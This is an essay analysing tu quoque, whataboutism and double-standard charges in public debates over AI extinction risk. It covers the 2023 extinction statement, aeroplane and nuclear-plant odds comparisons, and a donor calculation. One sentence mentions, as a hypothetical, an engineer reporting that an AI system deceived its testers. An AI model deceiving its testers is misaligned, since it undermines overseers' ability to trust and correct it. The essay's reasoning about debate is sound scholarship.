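# Tu Quoque and Selective-Neglect Charges in Debates over AI Risk

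## The two charges and who makes them

The dispute over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction is partly about the people in it. Critics of the worry accuse those who hold it of ignoring climate change, nuclear war and other serious risks (the neglect charge). Those who hold the worry say that the people who dismiss it would refuse the same odds of disaster in any other setting, such as on an aeroplane or beside a nuclear plant (the odds charge). Both charges belong to the family of the tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), a reply that answers a claim by pointing to an inconsistency in the person who makes it.

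In July 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warned in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, that making extinction from AI a global priority seemed "likely to distract our attention from other more pressing matters outside of AI". They listed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. All four writers are AI insiders. Three belong to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the fourth is a vice president at Google.

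The best-known version of the odds charge compares AI to an aeroplane. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay published on 24 March 2023, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine that half of the engineers who built a plane had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 per cent, and then asked, "Would you still board?" The figures came from a 2022 survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparably bad.

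Neither passage is a charge of inconsistency until someone applies it to a particular person. Richards and colleagues forecast where attention would go, but did not say that any particular person ignores the climate. Harari and colleagues put their question to the reader, and blamed only the technology companies racing "to put all of humanity on that plane".

### Terms

An everyday example illustrates most of the terms. A woman tells her neighbor that soot has built up in his chimney and could catch fire this winter. If he calls her a busybody, he is making an ad hominem argument, which attacks the speaker without addressing her claim. If he answers that she has not swept her own chimney in ten years, he is making a tu quoque, which is an ad hominem argument about inconsistency. If he doesn't know what she does about her own chimney but says that she would never pay for a sweep in his place,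 he is making a subjunctive tu quoque, which rests on what a person would say or do in other circumstances. If he asks why she isn't complaining about the wiring across the road, he is using whataboutism, which answers a complaint about one matter by raising another, so that attention moves away from the first.

None of the four answers removes the soot, which is why logic textbooks class such replies as informal fallacies, meaning arguments that fail through their content or relevance (formal fallacies fail through their logical structure). Shariatmadari (2025) made the same point about a real case in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, which discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but wrote that someone can be "inconsistent, a serial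 doom-monger, and still be right".

Although tu quoque is labelled a fallacy, some uses of it are reasonable. Suppose a neighbour tells a man that his chimney is full of soot, and he has only her word for it. If her brother is the local sweep, the man has a decent reason to get a second opinion. Philosophers have developed schemes for distinguishing reasonable uses from bad ones, all of which depend on what conclusion the accuser wants to draw.

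Personal attacks are easy to find in this debate. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI firms were gambling with everyone's lives. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, defended Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), though he thinks Coxon's extinction scenario is wrong. Marcus reported that one thread had portrayed Coxon, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative, and that someone else had called him an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

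A double standard means applying different tests to two cases that do not differ in any relevant way. The man with the chimney may have his car serviced every year for fear of an engine fire, yet call sweeping a waste of money. That looks like a double standard, unless he has reason to think that engines catch fire more often than chimneys. Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the conclusion a person wants to reach as well as by the evidence. The man doesn't want to pay for a sweep, so he stops searching as soon as he finds one web page saying that a sweep every five years is enough.

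In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes something like this in himself. He writes that climate change had long been his "anxiety of choice", and that part of him resisted thinking about AI because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He compares this with his decision, years earlier, not to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. His case reverses the neglect charge, since he was attending to climate change and avoiding AI. It is also unusually good evidence because he reported the motive himself, which an outside accuser normally has to infer.

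A subjective probability is a number for how confident somebody is. If the woman says that the chimney has a one in five chance of catching fire, she is putting a figure on her own judgement, not quoting an insurer's records of chimney fires. The same is true of p(doom), the AI industry's jargon for the probability that AI will cause human extinction (some people also use it for lesser catastrophes). After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems act as people intend), put his figure above 10 per cent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar objection in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), calling predictions guesses, not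 facts. That seems a fair description of the number, but it leaves open whether the guess is a good one.

Such figures also change as people repeat them. Hubinger's forecast covers the decade to 2036, but both Shendruk and The Irish Times reported it as a chance of extinction by 2030. The Irish Times also credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", apparently meaning Coxon. An odds charge based on "10 per cent by 2030" therefore relies on a forecast that Hubinger did not make.

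An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid impact would qualify, but a war that killed millions and left the survivors able to rebuild would not. Simon Beard, who studies such risks, says in the Future of Life Institute's *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat* that different groups draw the lines between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" in different places. This matters for the neglect charge because people can agree that climate change is a very serious risk but disagree about whether it is an existential one.

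### Whom the neglect charge can fit

The Noema article replied to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction by AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the Center kept the text short to make that easier.

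The crude version of the neglect charge, that these people forgot about nuclear war, fails against the signatories because the statement they signed lists nuclear war as a priority. Narrower versions survive. The statement leaves out climate change, even though some people who study it signed, and someone can sign without ever spending time or money on nuclear war. Richards and colleagues make an argument that does not depend on silence about other risks. Starting from the finite attention of people and institutions, they conclude that some research on AI extinction should go on, but that it does not merit the rank of climate change, nuclear war or pandemic prevention.

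An older dispute shows a version of the charge that is easier to check, because it concerns a published passage. In a November article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Émile Torres (2022) accused the philosopher William MacAskill of an "insouciant attitude" to climate change. Torres was objecting to a passage in MacAskill's recent book, where MacAskill found it hard to see how even 7 to 10 degrees of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Torres then asked a number of leading researchers about MacAskill's claims.

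### The charges in 2025 and 2026

Coxon's resignation brought the neglect charge back. In his post on X he had written, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), an article on the website Science and Culture, replies, "Not even nuclear war?" This is a fair objection to Coxon's ranking, since he did put AI above everything else. But it is weak evidence that he neglects nuclear war, because a person can rank one danger first and still worry about others. The article then argues that the nuclear industry has had security breaches too, yet the Doomsday Clock (a symbolic clock of how close humanity is to catastrophe) has not reached midnight since 1947. It thus treats nuclear war first as a danger that Coxon should have remembered and a few lines later as one that people have lived with for decades.

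Marcus made a related complaint in response to Coxon's television interview with Anderson Cooper. He wrote that AI is already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse. This is a distraction argument, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention or resources away from harms that are more certain or more urgent. It depends on crowding out, a causal effect in which more attention or money for one problem leaves less for another. It does not require anyone to be inconsistent.

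The odds charge has had a busier time. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a press article from December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell swapped the aeroplane for a nuclear plant. If people accept a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year, he reasoned, then an acceptable chance of extinction must lie somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His targets were the AI developers. The article had just quoted the chances of catastrophe that some of them had given: 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google and 20 per cent from Elon Musk. Russell concluded that present systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. (That multiple implies an actual risk of about one in a thousand, far below the executives' own figures, so he was either being generous or using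 other numbers.)

Two months later Russell criticised governments, telling the news agency AFP that they were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (*AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the political commentator BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) used the aeroplane comparison again in a newsletter, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, complaining that "nobody in charge" seemed to care about a Nobel laureate's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. President Trump's campaign to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" prompted the piece.

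The accused in these cases are companies, governments and people in power, and none is a named sceptic who thinks the risk is tiny. When an executive has publicly said "25 per cent", critics making the odds charge can use the executive's own number. They have no comparably high number to use against a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million, and who can answer that he would happily board a plane with those odds. Some object to the comparison itself. The day after the New York Times essay appeared, Noah Giansiracusa (2023) protested that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, and that the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers".

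### Where the two charges differ

The neglect charge is an ordinary tu quoque, in the terms above, because it concerns what people do attend to. Their articles, signatures, grants and working hours are all, in principle, open to inspection, which can show the charge to be plainly false. The odds charge is a subjunctive tu quoque because it concerns what people would do in another case. Nobody has offered Pichai a seat on a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, so the accuser has to predict that he would refuse. That prediction is safe, but the charge is weak in its claim that the plane and the AI system are the same case.

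Neither form belongs to one camp. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog's discussion of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, mocks sceptics who hold that no catastrophe could destroy humanity because none ever has, and who then "panic about global warming or the fertility decline". That is a charge against sceptics, and it rests on conduct, though the blog names nobody. Richards and colleagues supply the reverse. If researchers really believed that AI presented a plausible threat of extinction, they ask, shouldn't everyone stop AI research at once, or even bomb data centres? They suspect that most researchers would say no, and infer that those researchers do not believe in the threat as much as they suppose. This is a subjunctive tu quoque against the worried, in the very article that supplies the standard neglect charge. (It also skips the possibility that someone takes the threat seriously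 and thinks that bombing data centres would make things worse.)

A judge of any such charge, from either camp, has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. What does the accuser want the charge to prove? It could be that the claim about AI is false, that the speaker deserves less trust, or that money should go elsewhere, and an inconsistency bears on each of these differently.
2. If it is a neglect charge, do the accused in fact neglect the other risks, and does concern about AI leave less attention or money for them?
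3. If it is an odds charge, are the two sets of odds alike in where they come from, what period they cover and what the person stands to gain by taking the risk?
4. Does a double standard remain, or do the two sides simply assign different probabilities to the same event?
5. If an inconsistency remains, how strongly does it point to motivated reasoning, when ignorance or an ordinary division of labour might produce the same pattern?
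6. Is the charge worth raising, how should the accused answer it, and what are listeners likely to make of the exchange?

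## Working out what the charge is meant to prove

Suppose a researcher signs a public warning about AI, and a critic shows that she has never done anything about nuclear war. The critic might conclude that the warning is false, that she does not believe it, that she is a poor judge of such matters, that nobody could do what she proposes, or only that two of her commitments clash and she should revise one of them. People who make the charge in public seldom say which of these five they mean.

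Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, sorts such charges into six schemes, numbered TQ1 to TQ6. He covers only practical inconsistency, where someone's conduct conflicts with her proposals, not cognitive inconsistency, where her statements contradict each other.

### Smoker Dad, Gore's Airplane and Drinker Dad

In Aikin's first example, Smoker Dad, a father tells his son not to smoke because it is unhealthy and addictive. The son answers that his father smokes too and has no right to lecture him. Textbooks turn this into a short argument (TQ1): the father recommends a course of action for a stated reason, he does not follow it, and so the reason is false or the action is not worth taking. This argument fails in the same way as the replies about the sooty chimney. The conference paper *Tu Quoque?* (2002) describes one exception. If someone makes a general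 claim about human beings and is himself a counterexample, pointing to him refutes the claim. The exception does not cover "AI could cause human extinction", because that is not a general claim about human beings.

Aikin notices that the son never called smoking harmless. He attacked his father's credibility, and the conclusion of TQ2 is that the father is no authority on smoking. Its first premise is that the father recommends not smoking but smokes, so he is insincere about the recommendation or the reason for it. Its second is that nobody can be an authority on a matter without being sincere about it.

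Inferring insincerity from conduct relies on the saying that actions speak louder than words, and Aikin accepts the inference only under certain conditions. The circumstances must be similar. A father who sends a small child to bed at 7.30 and stays up late himself has no double standard, because adults need less sleep. The conduct must also be a stable habit. A vegetarian who regularly eats lunch at a barbecue does not mean what she says about meat, but one who gives in once to an exceptional barbecue is only weak-willed. Finally, the conduct must be close in time to the recommendation and be the person's own adult choice, so pointing out that an atheist was an altar boy thirty years ago does not refute him. Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology is too old to show whether he is sincere about AI today, though it may still count against his record as a forecaster.

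The target can also be somebody outside the conversation (TQ3). In Gore's Airplane, one person says that Al Gore has shown global warming to be serious, and another replies that Gore travels by aeroplane. The reply harms the first speaker's case because she was relying on Gore. Much of the argument over AI is open to this kind of reply, since most people who quote a probability of extinction are quoting somebody else's. If the Nobel laureate whose estimate supported the newsletter's aeroplane comparison turned out not to believe it, that would weaken the newsletter's case, but not the case of somebody who had reached the same worry without him. Matthews, in *Attacking authority*, adds that an absent expert has had no chance to explain himself, so this kind of criticism challenges him without refuting him.

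Drinker Dad gives the same advice about smoking, but his son objects that he drinks too much and is a womaniser. The son is complaining that his father ignores other good advice about how to live, and so is a poor guide to the whole subject. The father's conduct does not contradict his advice about smoking. Aikin's scheme for this argument (TQ4) places the recommendation in an area that contains other truths and sound recommendations. Anyone who regularly disregards those is not an authority in the area, and therefore not an authority on this recommendation.

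Aikin's doubtful case is the same move made against an absent authority (TQ5). William Bennett, a public champion of virtue, turned out to be a gambler, and critics asked how he could preach to anyone. Bennett had criticised dishonesty, disloyalty and cowardice. The charge fails unless his gambling clearly belongs in the same area as those vices, and Aikin thinks it a stretch to put high-stakes poker there.

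### The area that the neglect charge needs

The neglect charge has the same form as the Drinker Dad case. A person who warns about AI and ignores the climate has not contradicted herself, because worrying about one thing does not commit her to worrying about everything. Her critic has to identify an area that includes both subjects and show that she regularly gets the rest of it wrong.

If the area is the behaviour of AI systems, climate change falls outside it, because a computer scientist who has never read a climate report may still know a great deal about how such systems fail. If the area is concern for humanity in general, the charge applies to anyone who has ever neglected any problem. The charge works best when the area is the comparison of large risks, where people decide which dangers to civilisation deserve attention and how much. AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change all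 belong there, and someone who has studied only one of them closely is badly placed to rank them.

Whether the neglect charge applies depends largely on what the accused has claimed. Coxon ranked AI above every other human activity, so it applies to him. The signatories of the 2023 statement made a milder comparison, placing AI risk "alongside" other risks. MacAskill's passage on extreme warming is a judgement about one of the risks being compared, so if Torres is right that it was careless, it counts directly against MacAskill's competence to judge such risks. An engineer who reports only that a particular system deceived its testers has not ranked any risks, so the charge does not apply to her.

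Even within the right area, leaving a risk alone is not always a failure. Richards and colleagues themselves call a large asteroid strike a known existential risk, but defend the relatively small amount spent on preventing one because a strike is improbable. To prove incompetence, a critic therefore has to show both that the accused neglected a risk and that they should have addressed it.

### When an inconsistency bears on the argument

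An obvious objection is that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. If the researcher has given her reasons, her critic should examine those rather than her habits. Aikin concedes much of this. He says that a debater who is losing on the substance may turn to his opponent's character because he can gain an advantage there, and that this practice makes people suffer socially for having views.

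But he also thinks that inconsistency can be "meta evidence", which is evidence about the quality of somebody's arguments. An insincere or incompetent speaker is more likely to have picked the convenient facts and skipped the standard objections, and a listener who does not know the field will have trouble spotting this. That listener can sensibly ask why the speaker does not act on the argument if it is so good. Such evidence becomes less useful as the listener's own knowledge grows, and someone who has checked the argument step by step has little need for it.

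Matthews separates arguments *from* authority, where a speaker cites an expert, from arguments *with* authority, where the speaker is the expert and offers her own standing as support. He thinks inconsistency does the most damage to the second kind. The 2023 statement is almost purely an argument *with* authority, because it is a single sentence with no supporting argument and its force comes from who signed it, so the signatories' competence is a fair subject. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book of arguments, which a reader can weigh without trusting either of them.

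Insincerity and incompetence are also rival explanations, so a critic should be careful about alleging both. Matthews describes an Australian marketing executive who began a television interview by explaining how well advertising changes behaviour, then denied any real link between advertising and teenage smoking. The audience could reasonably stop deferring to him until he sorted out his position. But Matthews concedes in a note that the executive may simply have lied when he denied the link. In that case he did understand advertising, and his earlier statements were good evidence against him.

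### Impracticable proposals and tu quoque judo

Aikin's last scheme (TQ6) is an argument that a proposal cannot work. It assumes that someone who recommends a plan thinks she should follow it too, and that she will regularly do so unless she lacks the means, her circumstances differ, or the plan is impracticable. If she has the means and her circumstances are similar, but she still does not follow the plan, it must be impracticable. Since nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, nobody should follow it.

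This is rather hasty, because the list of explanations leaves out weakness of will, which Aikin himself used to excuse the vegetarian at the barbecue. He is more interested in how the accused can turn the charge around, a move he calls tu quoque judo. Gore has the motive to stop flying and more means than almost anybody. If even he cannot manage without aeroplanes, that supports his complaint that governments and industry have done too little about the alternatives. Aikin compares him to a passenger in a train robbery who says that everyone should rush the robber. The passengers will win if they all move together, but one who goes alone will be shot, so the passenger is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat. Smoker Dad can make the same move, since a man who smokes while believing that he shouldn't is a good example of addiction.

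Neither the neglect charge nor the odds charge leads naturally to a conclusion about practicability. Someone's silence about the climate, for example, does not show that making AI safe is impossible. A related charge does bear on practicability. Some AI executives call their product a danger to humanity and keep building it, and a critic could infer that slowing down is unrealistic. The Center for Humane Technology's interview *Yuval Noah Harari* includes the reply developers usually give, that they would like to slow down but cannot trust the others. If that is true, their conduct is evidence that an agreement is missing, and so it supports the case for one. The train robbery analogy fits these developers less well than it fits Gore, though, because they earn money from what they build and add to the danger they describe, while a passenger who stays in his seat earns nothing from the robbery.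 It would be reasonable to ask such a company what it has done to get other developers to act together.

### The odds charge, premise by premise

Aikin's schemes all use things that people have done. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011), in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, analyse the subjunctive tu quoque, as in the remark "you'd be singing a different tune". The basic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

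1. In her present conditions, the speaker says one thing.
2. In certain other conditions, she would say the opposite.
3. The other conditions are the right ones for judging the matter, and her present conditions are not.
4. So the opposite is true, or at least she is not justified in what she says now.

Their unsound example concerns capital punishment. Someone tells an opponent of the death penalty that she would change her mind if a murderer had killed her child. She might, but victims tend to overestimate the harm done to them, just as perpetrators underestimate it, so a grieving parent is worse placed than a calm outsider to judge what punishment is proportionate. The argument fails because its third premise is false.

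In their sound example, a fan of the Tennessee Titans, an American football team, complains that the media unfairly call his team dirty, and someone replies that he would see the cheap shots if he supported any other team. This time the third premise is true, because loyalty distorts what fans see. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Hastorf and Cantril polled Dartmouth and Princeton supporters after a game and found that each side interpreted it in its own team's favour. The two examples differ in whether the imagined change would improve the person's judgement or make it worse.

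The odds charge fits this pattern. Take an executive who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and carries on:

1. At his company, the executive holds that a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is a risk worth taking.
2. At the door of an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, he would hold that such a risk is not worth taking.
3. The aeroplane door is the right place to judge such a risk, and his company is not.
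4. So the risk is not worth taking, or at least he is not justified in thinking that it is.

(The accuser usually infers the opening premise from the fact that the company goes on building. Few executives would put it so baldly.)

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. In its favour, a passenger does not profit from the risk and has a vivid sense of what is at stake, while the executive has money, rivals and staff to think about, and no date for the danger. If imagining himself about to board the aeroplane removes the executive's interest in the answer, his case resembles the football fan's. But the aeroplane also brings fear, and a passenger loses little by refusing because there will be another flight. If fear produces the executive's refusal, his case is closer to the grieving parent's.

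Which of these is closer probably depends on who is accused. For an executive with a fortune in the company, the aeroplane plausibly removes a bias. For an academic sceptic who earns nothing from AI, it removes very little bias and only adds fear, so the third premise is much weaker against him.

An AI executive facing the odds charge is already exposed to the danger, since human extinction would include him. The charge therefore differs from a complaint that someone exempts himself from his own rule. Anderson and colleagues give an example of that complaint, about the pundits Rush Limbaugh and Newt Gingrich, who both opposed gay marriage in the name of traditional marriage after several divorces each. Had the law applied the traditional norm consistently, both men would have had to stay with their first wives, and Anderson and colleagues expect that enthusiasm for the norm would then have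 died quickly. That argument works by making the speaker suffer under his own rule. The plane comparison can change how real the danger feels to the executive and what he stands to gain, but he is exposed to the danger either way.

### Lumer's objections

In *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, a commentary on that paper, Lumer (2011) welcomes the idea of a subjunctive tu quoque but denies that such replies are ever good arguments. A contradiction shows that at least one of two commitments is wrong without showing which. Lumer counts five ways of resolving it. A person can give up either the present claim or the other one, and then keep the remaining claim or leave it open, which gives four ways. The fifth is to give up both.

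This objection weakens the odds charge less than most others. The accused executive could in theory resolve the conflict by deciding that he would board the plane after all, but nobody is going to say that, which is presumably why accusers choose the example. So he has to either revise his tolerance of the risk from AI or deny that the two commitments conflict. Giansiracusa did the latter when he objected that the numbers were made up. That is a good reply if the cases differ in a way that matters.

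Lumer also warns that the premise about what someone would do is risky, because the accused can deny it and knows his own mind better than the accuser does. The denial would be hard to believe if the chance were 10 per cent. A forum post, *Video Link*, quotes a television interview in which Raskin described the aeroplane to his interviewer, Holt, who answered, "Leave me at the gate!" But the premise is secure only while the odds are high, so it fails against a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million.

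Lumer's most serious objection is to the premise that one set of conditions is the right one for judging. If "right" means that people in those conditions always judge correctly, the premise is false, since people make mistakes in all conditions. If it means only that the conditions help, the premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow. The accuser could instead say that judgements made in those conditions are correct far more often. But to establish that, she would already need to know which judgements are correct, so she would be assuming what she set out to prove. Lumer also doubts that people who make these remarks have any such premise in mind, and he thinks there are limits to how much an interpreter may add on their behalf.

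Anderson and colleagues answer with an example from the *Odyssey*. If somebody says that Odysseus never gets home, it is fair to reply that he would say otherwise if he read to the end, because everyone can see that a person who has finished the book is better placed to judge. This is a good answer to the claim that all such arguments assume their conclusion, but it does not work for the odds charge. Reading to the end supplies the fact in dispute, whereas standing at an aeroplane door teaches a person nothing about AI and at most shows him how much risk he is willing to bear.

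The odds charge therefore fails as a proof that the risk from AI is unacceptable. It survives in the weaker form that Lumer allows, as a request that the accused restore coherence by withdrawing a commitment or explaining the clash. This request still has some force, because an executive who has said "10 per cent" and would refuse the flight owes an answer, and his answer would be informative. He might admit that he never quite meant the figure, argue that the benefits of AI justify a risk that a holiday would not, or say that his stopping alone would make matters worse.

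Matthews argues that when a speaker cannot explain away an inconsistency, and there is no innocent explanation for that failure (such as having forgotten last year's view), others should stop accepting the claim on his word. Matthews draws on the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who held that such an argument establishes only what "this man is bound to admit" and never the general truth. An executive who has no reply therefore loses the right to have others take his word that the gamble is worth it, but the size of the gamble is as uncertain as before.

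### "What about climate change?"

People often phrase the neglect charge as a "what about?" question, and others then dismiss it as whataboutism. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, argues that this label doesn't settle whether an argument is bad, because some "what about?" arguments are good.

One of the bad ones she discusses is "What about guns?", which a listener sent to a radio programme on hearing that President Trump wanted to ban some flavours of vape pods. If the listener meant that vaping could be left alone because guns are worse, he committed the fallacy of relative privation, which rejects a concern by appealing to a more serious one. If he meant that the government could deal with only one of them, he offered a false dilemma. A question can also be a red herring, which distracts listeners with a related subject. Sometimes the complaint behind the question is justified but the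 conclusion still doesn't follow. For example, when his father tells him to tidy his room, a boy called Billy asks why his brother Bobby got out of it. Billy may have been treated unfairly, but that doesn't mean his room can be left untidy.

Bowell's good example is a question the journalist Owen Jones asked in March 2020: why did governments not treat the climate crisis as urgently as the coronavirus? He did not want them to do less about the virus. As Bowell reconstructs his argument, governments that can act on a certain scale against one threat should act on at least that scale against a graver one. Her test requires the excluded case to be sufficiently similar to the one under discussion and at least comparably serious.

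By that standard, "what about climate change?" is fair as a call for equal urgency but not as a way to dismiss AI risk. Richards and colleagues fall between these two uses. They want extinction from AI to rank lower, but their argument from finite attention is a false dilemma only if the limits on attention don't force the choice they describe. Russell's nuclear-plant version of the odds charge has the same structure as Jones's argument, since Russell asks for a stricter standard where the possible loss is greater.

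Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, point out that such questions are often about whether a speaker has considered everything relevant, and need not allege inconsistency. In one of their examples, Tamir wants a dishwasher and Ronda asks about the price, the heat in the flat and the installation, all of which he should think about. She then asks about noise, water, electricity and residue on the glasses, until his case looks weak merely because her list is long. Lists of neglected dangers can grow in the same way, and their length is not itself evidence.

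Casey and Aikin also reject the idea that every moral judgement is a ranking. In another example, one person criticises a country's treatment of gay people and another brings up state killings by the United States. They reply that ranking such wrongs requires first looking at each one separately, which is what the critic was doing. A researcher who studies only AI can use the same defence, as long as she makes no claim about how AI risk ranks against other problems.

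### What each charge can establish

O'Brien and Whelan observe in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that people also use a charge of hypocrisy to deny that someone has standing to speak. In Smoker Dad, the son's reply literally meant that his father had no standing. Standing is separate from the five conclusions, because someone with no right to lecture anybody can still be correct, sincere and well informed.

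| Conclusion | What it needs | Neglect charge | Odds charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | A general claim about people to which the speaker is a counterexample | No. A speaker's priorities do not alter what AI can do. | No. A refusal to fly is no evidence about AI. |
| The speaker is insincere | Habitual conduct against the speaker's own proposal, close in time and in similar circumstances | Rarely. Ignoring the climate does not conflict with fearing AI. | Possibly, if he gives a high figure and carries on. Money or pressure from rivals could also explain his conduct. |
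| The speaker is incompetent in the area | An area that contains both matters, and regular failure within it | Yes, if she claims to compare large risks and really does neglect some that matter. | Only if the area is deciding how much risk to accept and he cannot explain the clash. |
| The proposal is impracticable | A speaker who has the means to follow it, in similar circumstances, and regularly does not | No. Neglect of one risk does not show that reducing another is impossible. | No. Refusing a flight does not show whether anyone can slow AI down. |
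| The speaker must revise or explain something | Commitments that clash unless the speaker can explain the difference | Yes, if she has ranked the risks without examining the others. | Yes, against someone who accepts the high figure. Against a sceptic who rejects it, no. |

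## Checking whether people who worry about AI neglect other risks

When someone says that people who worry about AI ignore climate change or nuclear war, the complaint could be any of these:

- The worriers deny the other risks or play them down.
- They accept the other risks but give them less effort than those risks deserve.
- Their talk about AI crowds the other risks out of public attention, whatever they themselves believe or do.

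To show that people who worry about AI deny other risks, a critic needs their own statements or a survey of the same people about several risks. Effort is harder to judge, because the critic needs a standard for how much each risk should have got as well as records of the grants and working hours it did get. To show crowding out, the critic has to show that climate change or nuclear war would have had more attention if people had talked less about AI. Whether the people who worry about AI are sincere doesn't affect this last charge.

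Critics who say that people worried about AI neglect other risks often don't distinguish between what these people believe, what they work on and what the public hears from them. For example, the philosopher Huw Price, in an article on how the public discusses risk (*Big bang, low bar*, 2024), cites a Washington Post piece in which critics said that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". That could refer to any of the three.

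### Denial

The charge that people who worry about AI deny all other risks doesn't fit the signatories of the 2023 statement. The passage by MacAskill that Torres attacked is more open to criticism, but it is one philosopher's judgement, and someone can doubt that warming would directly cause civilisation to collapse and still think it would be terrible.

The limited survey evidence suggests that people who worry about AI also tend to worry about other risks. The German broadcaster DW reported on research finding that about one in three Americans considers an apocalypse personal and imminent. Billet, who discussed the findings, said that people who expect to live to see it rate dangers such as climate change, pandemics and AI as more serious than other people do, and want costly action against them.

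Fear of catastrophe may therefore be partly a general outlook, so that a person who worries about one disaster is more likely to worry about another. But this research concerned people who expect the end of the world, and someone awaiting the Last Judgement may have little in common with a computer scientist who has estimated p(doom). A better test would be to ask AI researchers how serious they think nuclear war and climate change are, then compare the answers of those who think AI catastrophe is likely with the answers of those who think it is unlikely.

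### Effort, with some numbers

It would be no surprise if the people most worried about AI spent most of their effort on it. A critic who calls that neglect has to say how much effort the other risks deserved.

Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He makes this argument against an editorial in the journal Nature that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. The same principle applies to nuclear war and climate change, so someone who uses it to justify worrying about AI cannot dismiss either of them. But it is only a partial standard, because it identifies which risks deserve some attention, and a donor with a limited budget also needs to know where the next dollar would do the most good.

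Suppose that such a donor accepts the estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. She has a million dollars to give. Suppose also that it would remove either a millionth of the risk from AI or a hundred-thousandth of the risk from nuclear war. (These two fractions are invented, and they assume that money works ten times better against nuclear war.) The reduction in total risk is then:

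- AI: 1/10 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 10 million
- Nuclear war: 1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 100 million

Her million does ten times as much good when she spends it on AI. If she applies the same standard to her next million, she will keep giving to AI and give nothing to prevent nuclear war until the best AI projects are fully funded and another million would remove less than a ten-millionth of the AI risk. Her giving is completely one-sided even though she judges both risks by the same rule.

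The result depends heavily on Ord's figure for AI. If she put that risk at 1 in 100 and kept everything else the same, the two causes would be equal, and below 1 in 100 she should fund work on nuclear war instead. A critic who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 will therefore see her giving as neglect, but his disagreement with her is about the probability.

It also depends on what she counts. Suppose she cares about the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people alive now, and assumes for simplicity that an existential catastrophe would kill them all. Her million saves 800 lives in expectation if spent on AI, and 80 if spent on preventing a nuclear war that kills everyone. But a nuclear war could also kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors. If a war that kills 500 million has a 1 in 5 chance of happening this century, the expected toll is 100 million, and reducing that by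 a hundred-thousandth saves another 1,000 lives.

| What the donor counts | $1 million spent on AI | $1 million spent on nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | Falls by 1 in 10 million | Falls by 1 in 100 million |
| Expected deaths, existential catastrophes only | 800 fewer | 80 fewer |
| Expected deaths, including a smaller nuclear war | 800 fewer | 1,080 fewer |

Nuclear war now ranks above AI, and would as long as the chance of the smaller war was above about 14 per cent. (The table leaves out smaller AI disasters, which would raise the 800.) If she also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction, AI ranks first again, because a war with survivors doesn't prevent those births.

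Richards and colleagues distrust this kind of reasoning and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero outweighs every lesser harm. The donor's calculation avoids this problem because all her numbers are finite, though counting trillions of future people comes close to it.

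A lopsided record of grants doesn't establish that a donor neglects other risks. A critic would do better to ask what the donor is trying to achieve and whether she has looked at the alternatives. If she says she wants to save as many lives as possible this century but has never considered nuclear wars that fall short of extinction, she has made the kind of mistake in comparing large risks that the Drinker Dad scheme requires.
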